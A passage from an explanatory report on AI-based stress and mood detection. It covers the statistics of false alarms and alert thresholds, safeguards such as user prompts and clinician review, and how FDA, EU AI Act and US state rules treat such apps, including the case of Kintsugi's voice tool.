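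None of these studies followed people through months of daily alerts, so they don't show whether users would learn to ignore a bad sensor or gradually come to see themselves as anxious. But the short-term results already suggest that alerts can make accuracy harder to measure. If a watch displays "signs of stress" before asking for a mood entry, some users will report stress because of the message. The company could then count a false alert as a correct detection, and training on that entry would reinforce the model's error. An app can avoid this by asking for the mood entry before showing its estimate.

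### Repeated false alarms

A detector that checks all day has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each hour, and someone wears it for 16 hours without being stressed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

The wearer would get at least one false alarm on 56% of such days, or five or six false alarms a week. Limiting false alarms to one day in ten would require an hourly rate below about 0.7%. The problem is worse for a detector that decides every minute, since a rate of only 0.1% per minute would cause a false alarm on 62% of days. This is a good reason to group minutes into episodes and impose a quiet period after each alert, as Sense2Stop did.

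In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. Someone who drinks three coffees might get four false alerts before lunch and none afterwards. If the average hourly rate stays the same, clustering reduces the number of days with a false alarm but not the total number of alarms. Some people also get more of them than others. In the second Austrian trial, the number of triggers in three days ranged from none to 39 per person. Some of those 39 may have been responses to real strain, but they average 13 a day, and few people would want to do that many breathing exercises.

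### When an alert is worth sending

Whether to act on an estimate depends on the probability that the person needs help and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Call the probability p. Acting does harm only if the person doesn't need help, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

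p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The table applies this to three responses to a possible crisis. The harm values are invented, and the value for a miss is the harm that the particular response would have prevented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a helpline number to the reply | 1 | 99 | 1% |
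| Message a parent | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Call the emergency services | 600 | 400 | 60% |

If one in 1,000 messages involved a crisis, about 11% of the alerts from Verily's filter would be correct. Given the harm a wrong decision could do in each case, that is ample for showing a helpline number but far too low for messaging a parent, so a single threshold for every response would be wrong for most of them.

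The formula also shows why accuracy alone can't justify an alert. If the response doesn't help, a miss does no harm, and the threshold rises to 100%. The Austrian results suggest that sensor-timed breathing exercises are close to this case. Healthy students felt better by about the same amount after a random prompt as after a sensor-timed one, so they lost little if the app missed the detected moment.

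A screening tool is useful only if its result changes what someone should do. In the earlier example of Kintsugi's voice tool in general use, about 23% of flagged people and 4% of unflagged people had a high PHQ-9 score. Suppose a clinic uses the tool to decide who should complete the questionnaire. If missing a high scorer is less than about three times as bad as giving an unnecessary questionnaire, the clinic shouldn't give the questionnaire even to flagged people. If it is more than about 23 times as bad, the clinic should give everyone the questionnaire. The voice result matters only between those limits. Since a nine-question form takes a few minutes and untreated depression can last for months, many clinics would probably be above the upper limit.

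In practice, both inputs are unreliable. The probability has to be realistic, but the confidence scores from untrained audio language models were worse than a fixed guess. False alarms also do more harm as they repeat, because someone who has dismissed five useless alerts may dismiss the sixth even if it matters.

### Safeguards

Asking the user is the easiest safeguard for everyday stress. Suppose a sensor's alerts are right 20% of the time, 80% of distressed users admit to it when asked, and 90% of the others say they are fine. A "yes" raises the probability of distress from 20% to 67%, and a "no" lowers it to 5%. That is enough to decide whether to offer a breathing exercise. In a possible crisis, 5% is still above the 1% threshold in the table, so the app should show the helpline number even to someone who says they are fine.

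Some apps could do without the sensor. Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, used short smartphone questionnaires to decide when to offer an exercise. The RELAX pilot collected 85% to 100% of the possible questionnaire data but only 45% to 60% of the possible wristband data. Kunas and colleagues paid participants €80, though, so ordinary users would probably answer less often. The Austrian students, who could earn only course credit, answered 69% of prompts in one trial and 60% in the other. Questions also become a burden. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses*, the plan for a trial with 210 adults, calls for eight surveys a day for four weeks, or 224 per person.

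Abstaining works best when the software can detect bad data, such as readings from a loose sensor or from a wearer who is running. It works poorly when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result, as Kintsugi's tool did with men. An app should also show when it has abstained, because if a watch displays nothing, the wearer or a parent may assume that all is well.

Clinician review makes sense where a false alarm has serious consequences, and Cerebral's specialists showed that it can be fast. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. Verily's filter would raise 898 alerts in 100,000 messages, and at two minutes each, clinicians would need about 30 hours to read them and find 99 real crises. Reviewers also need the message or recording itself, because they can't check a score on its own. A clinician who sees the score before talking to the patient may just agree with it. Having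 clinicians record their own judgement first would reduce that risk and provide data on how often the software was wrong.

Other designs leave the interpretation to the user. MOODS, a study by the research centre MD2K, tracked stress with a wearable and prompted participants to log what had caused it. MD2K's *Key Findings and Insights from MOODS Study* reports that participants recorded 11,222 stressors, became more aware of them and made changes to their daily lives. Their stress ratings also fell over 14 weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could have come from the logging, the time of year or stressed people dropping out.

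A log entry such as "argument with my landlord", written in response to an alert, gives the user something to act on, unlike a stress score of 71. If the alert was false, the user can record that nothing happened. The prompt "What stressed you?" assumes the user was stressed, as the label "stress" did in the experiment by Hollis and colleagues. A neutral question about the raised pulse lets the user answer that they had just climbed the stairs. Prompting suits people who are well enough to reflect, but it can't protect someone in a crisis who doesn't reply.

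## What regulators require and forbid

In the United States, an app that reports "your pulse is up" can face very different rules from one that reports "signs of depression," even if both use the same sensor and model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, looks mainly at what a company says its product is for. The rules in the European Union's AI Act depend more on the type of data and where people use the app, and those in a 2025 Illinois law depend on whether a therapist is involved.

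### The American line between wellness and medicine

Since 2016, US law has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if its maker intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and that use is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version in January, explains how the agency applies this rule. A product qualifies if it is intended only for general wellness and poses a low risk to safety. General wellness uses include stress management, relaxation and sleep management.

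A company can name a disorder if it words the claim cautiously. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that tracking them, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. A watch is also allowed to estimate heart rate variability and relate it to stress. The table applies the guidance to some messages a mood app might use. All are invented except the second, which is shortened from the guidance.

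| Message or claim | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Track your stress and unwind" | Wellness | Stress management, with no disease named |
| "Tracks your sleep and exercise, which may help living well with anxiety" | Wellness | Accepted wording about a healthy lifestyle |
| "This is outside your usual range. A health professional may be able to help" | Wellness | Names no disease and doesn't call the reading abnormal |
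| "Your voice shows signs of depression" | Medical device | Screens for a named disease |
| "You are above the cut-off for moderate depression" | Medical device | Uses a diagnostic threshold |
| "Clinical-grade mood tracking" | Medical device | Claims clinical accuracy |
| "Ask your doctor about a higher dose" | Medical device | Guides treatment |

The guidance doesn't require a stress score to measure stress. It states that wellness status does not establish that a product is safe or effective. In an example about an exercise log, it says that readings may be inaccurate but that this doesn't threaten safety if the company makes no disease claims. It does require validation for values that mimic clinical ones, such as blood pressure. A 0-to-100 stress score has no clinical equivalent, so Garmin's score can probably still qualify as a wellness feature even though it barely followed students'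 own reports of stress.

The boundary has critics. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that the two categories overlap, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says the new policy may help makers of wearables but also introduces ambiguities.

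### Evidence for a mental health device

The committee Zuckerman addressed is made up of outside experts who advise the FDA on digital health. Its meeting covered medical devices that use generative AI for mental health, but not general-purpose chatbots. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), agency staff describe three levels of oversight. An app with daily tips for reducing stress isn't a medical device. An app that gives people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder a "skill of the day" is a device, but the risk is so low that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules. An app that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs FDA review before it goes on sale.

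Jay Gupta, an FDA official who works on neurodiagnostic devices, explained that the term "diagnostic" covers not only software that identifies a disease but also software that helps to assess or monitor a patient, or to predict how a condition will develop. He mentioned vocal analysis, typing rhythm and facial expressions as possible inputs, so an app that tracks a patient's depression through their voice could be a diagnostic device.

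Companies can use the FDA's De Novo route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no close equivalent on the market. The agency weighs the probable benefits against the risks and may set conditions, typically software validation, clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, and a plan for monitoring performance after launch. Reviewers also consider who will see the result, what that person should do with it, and what other information they have. Canvas Dx, an autism diagnosis aid, went through this route in 2021.

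FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's advice on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating major depression. Members wanted trials with participants who resembled real patients, and analyses that considered missed cases and adverse events. They doubted that people on a waiting list would make a good comparison group. For a version that diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. The advice doesn't bind the FDA, and wellness apps have to provide far less evidence than the committee wanted for this chatbot.

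Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted companies to test, before authorisation, whether a model's behaviour changes over time. He argued that the FDA too often authorises products and leaves their problems for later study. He also warned that harmed customers may find it harder to sue a company that can point to FDA authorisation.

### Kintsugi and the De Novo route

Grace Chang, founder and chief executive of Kintsugi, also spoke at the meeting. Kintsugi made the voice tool that had a sensitivity of about 71% against the PHQ-9. The company closed in February 2026 and released most of its technology for anyone to use.

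Accounts of the closure disagree about what the FDA did. Nico's start-up newsletter, *4 Years in Limbo*, describes almost four years of waiting for clearance, which suggests that the agency had an application and was delaying a decision. Chang's slides for the meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, refer to a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests that she had already filed one.

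The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls the De Novo submission "upcoming", so it had not yet been filed. The slides list four one-hour "pre-submission" meetings between 2022 and 2025. At these meetings, a company gets the agency's views before it applies.

Later accounts fit this. Chang's closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, describes navigating the De Novo path but mentions neither an application nor a refusal. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states outright that Kintsugi never filed. The FDA therefore almost certainly had no application to refuse, and the delay came before filing. A government shutdown added to the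 delay. *US federal shutdown bites FDA* (McCarty, 2025) reported in October that the agency could not accept new applications that required a fee.

Kintsugi had been running the study it needed, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* says was planned to compare the tool with a clinician's structured interview in up to 1,000 American adults. This was a better test than the published one, which used the PHQ-9 as its reference. It would still have left gaps, because it excluded heavy smokers and people whose voice disorders affected their speech, and it took only English speakers even though Chang's slides called the tool "language-agnostic". The registry entry still listed the study as recruiting after the company closed, but Tundra Space's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* shows that the entry was last updated in April 2025, so we can't tell from it how far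 the study got.

### Was the process too slow?

Chang told the committee that rounds of feedback took 100 days or more, and that getting from first prototype to live use took about seven years. In her closing letter, she put the total investment at $30 million. Nico reports that the company had spent more than $16 million of its money on the FDA process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

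Chang also objected to the structured interview as the standard of proof. She said agreement on it was poor, with a kappa of 0.28, so even a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of only 75%. Errors in a reference label make a good model look worse, but 0.28 is also the kappa for major depression in the American Psychiatric Association's field trials of its DSM-5 diagnostic manual, where clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way. If Chang's number came from those trials, it is weak evidence about structured interviews, which are designed to make clinicians more consistent.

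She argued that because fewer than 4% of primary care visits include depression screening, a voice tool used at every visit would produce about 15 times as many usable results, even if it gave no answer 35% of the time. That figure includes incorrect results, and most flags would probably still be false alarms. A questionnaire given at every visit would also produce far more results than current screening does.

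Innolitics adds that patients can lose out when a useful tool never reaches them, and that Kintsugi might have survived if it had sold its product as wellness software. The second point is a fair criticism of the rules, which put the greatest burden on a company that openly claims to detect depression while allowing a competitor to sell similar software with a disclaimer.

According to the same article, the FDA asks for evidence before a product goes on sale because its maker has much less reason to pay for further studies afterwards. The agency's four meetings with Kintsugi covered what to compare the tool with, how accurate it had to be and whether it would help clinicians. The published study had not settled these questions, and a clinic buying the software would need the answers. Gupta said the FDA's concerns also included whether patients know what information a device is using. Chang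 told the committee that Kintsugi's tool ran in the background of appointments and was "invisible to the patient".

Faster clearance might not have saved the company. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, says Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt despite having three authorised products, because insurers want different evidence before they pay.

Kintsugi's models are now available to people who have not had to go through FDA review. Hart raises the possibility that employers or insurers could use them to screen people, but Chang considers underuse the more realistic risk. Nicholas Cummins of King's College London told Hart that released models often lack the training and testing records regulators expect, so another company couldn't simply finish Kintsugi's FDA application.

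### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU employer who used such a system to look for low mood in staff would probably break the law.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes the sound of a voice and probably pulse and skin conductance, but not the content of a typed message. An app that infers sadness from the flat tone of a spoken "I'm fine" is therefore covered, but one that infers it from the typed words probably isn't.

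The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit it to systems that use such data. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that analyses how someone types but not software that analyses written text. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

The medical exception is also narrow under the guidelines. It can cover therapeutic use of an approved medical device, but not general monitoring of stress at work or even systems that detect burnout or depression among employees or students. A school app for suicide risk, like the one Clarigent Health sold in Ohio, would need a good argument that it served a medical or safety purpose.

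Where the EU AI Act allows emotion recognition, Article 50 requires anyone using such a system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

Those heavier duties were also due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Until then, a company selling a mood app in Europe has to make sure people know the app infers their mood, but the Act doesn't yet require the company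 to show that the inference is accurate.

### Illinois and other states

American states have also begun to act. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) cites the example of Illinois, whose Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. The act bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

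The Act also prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans without the professional's review, or "detect emotions or mental states". Review by the professional makes AI treatment plans acceptable, but not emotion detection. A therapist apparently can't use mood-detection software even if the client agrees and the therapist checks every result.

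Unlike the EU definition, this wording doesn't depend on the type of signal, so it covers text as well as voice. Read literally, it could also cover a crisis detector like the one Cerebral used on patients' messages. The Act has no explicit exception for crises or FDA-authorised devices.

Nevada's 2025 law stops companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care and largely limits clinicians to using AI for administrative tasks. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. Neither law singles out emotion detection. New York has required companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and California has required a protocol for responding to such thoughts since January 2026. New York therefore requires companion chatbots to look for something that Illinois may forbid a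 therapist's software to look for.

### One app under three sets of rules

Suppose a patient records voice notes between appointments, and an app infers low mood from them and alerts the patient's therapist. The table compares this app with three variations.

| Version | FDA | EU AI Act | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers low mood from voice and alerts the therapist | Probably a medical device | Allowed with notice, with high-risk duties later | Therapist apparently may not use it |
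| Does the same from typed messages | Probably a medical device | Probably not emotion recognition | Therapist apparently may not use it |
| Shows a mood trend only to the user and names no disorder | Probably wellness | Voice version needs notice, with high-risk duties later | Ban on therapists' use doesn't apply |
| Alerts an employer to low mood in a worker's voice | Depends on the claims | Banned unless for medical or safety reasons | Ban on therapists' use doesn't apply |

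Under FDA rules, sending an alert doesn't by itself make an app a device. One of the FDA's examples of an app that isn't a device tells a healthcare provider about unhealthy eating. But an app that tracks someone in treatment for depression is monitoring a condition. The company could argue that the app only supports the therapist's judgement, since some software of that kind is exempt. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the FDA is more likely to call such software a device if clinicians can't see how it works. Few therapists could check why a neural network scored a voice as low in mood. The company should then expect to need something like Kintsugi's pivotal study.

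In Europe, the company could sell the app for private therapy as long as patients knew it was inferring their mood. If the company claimed that the app diagnosed or monitored depression, it would also have to comply with EU medical device law, which applies even if the AI Act's dates change.

The oddest result is in Illinois, where the therapist's involvement brings the app under the ban, even though clinician review is one of the better safeguards against false alarms. If the company removed the therapist and showed the estimate only to the user, it could probably sell the app in Illinois, provided it didn't offer therapy. The user would then get the same unreliable estimate without anyone qualified to question it.
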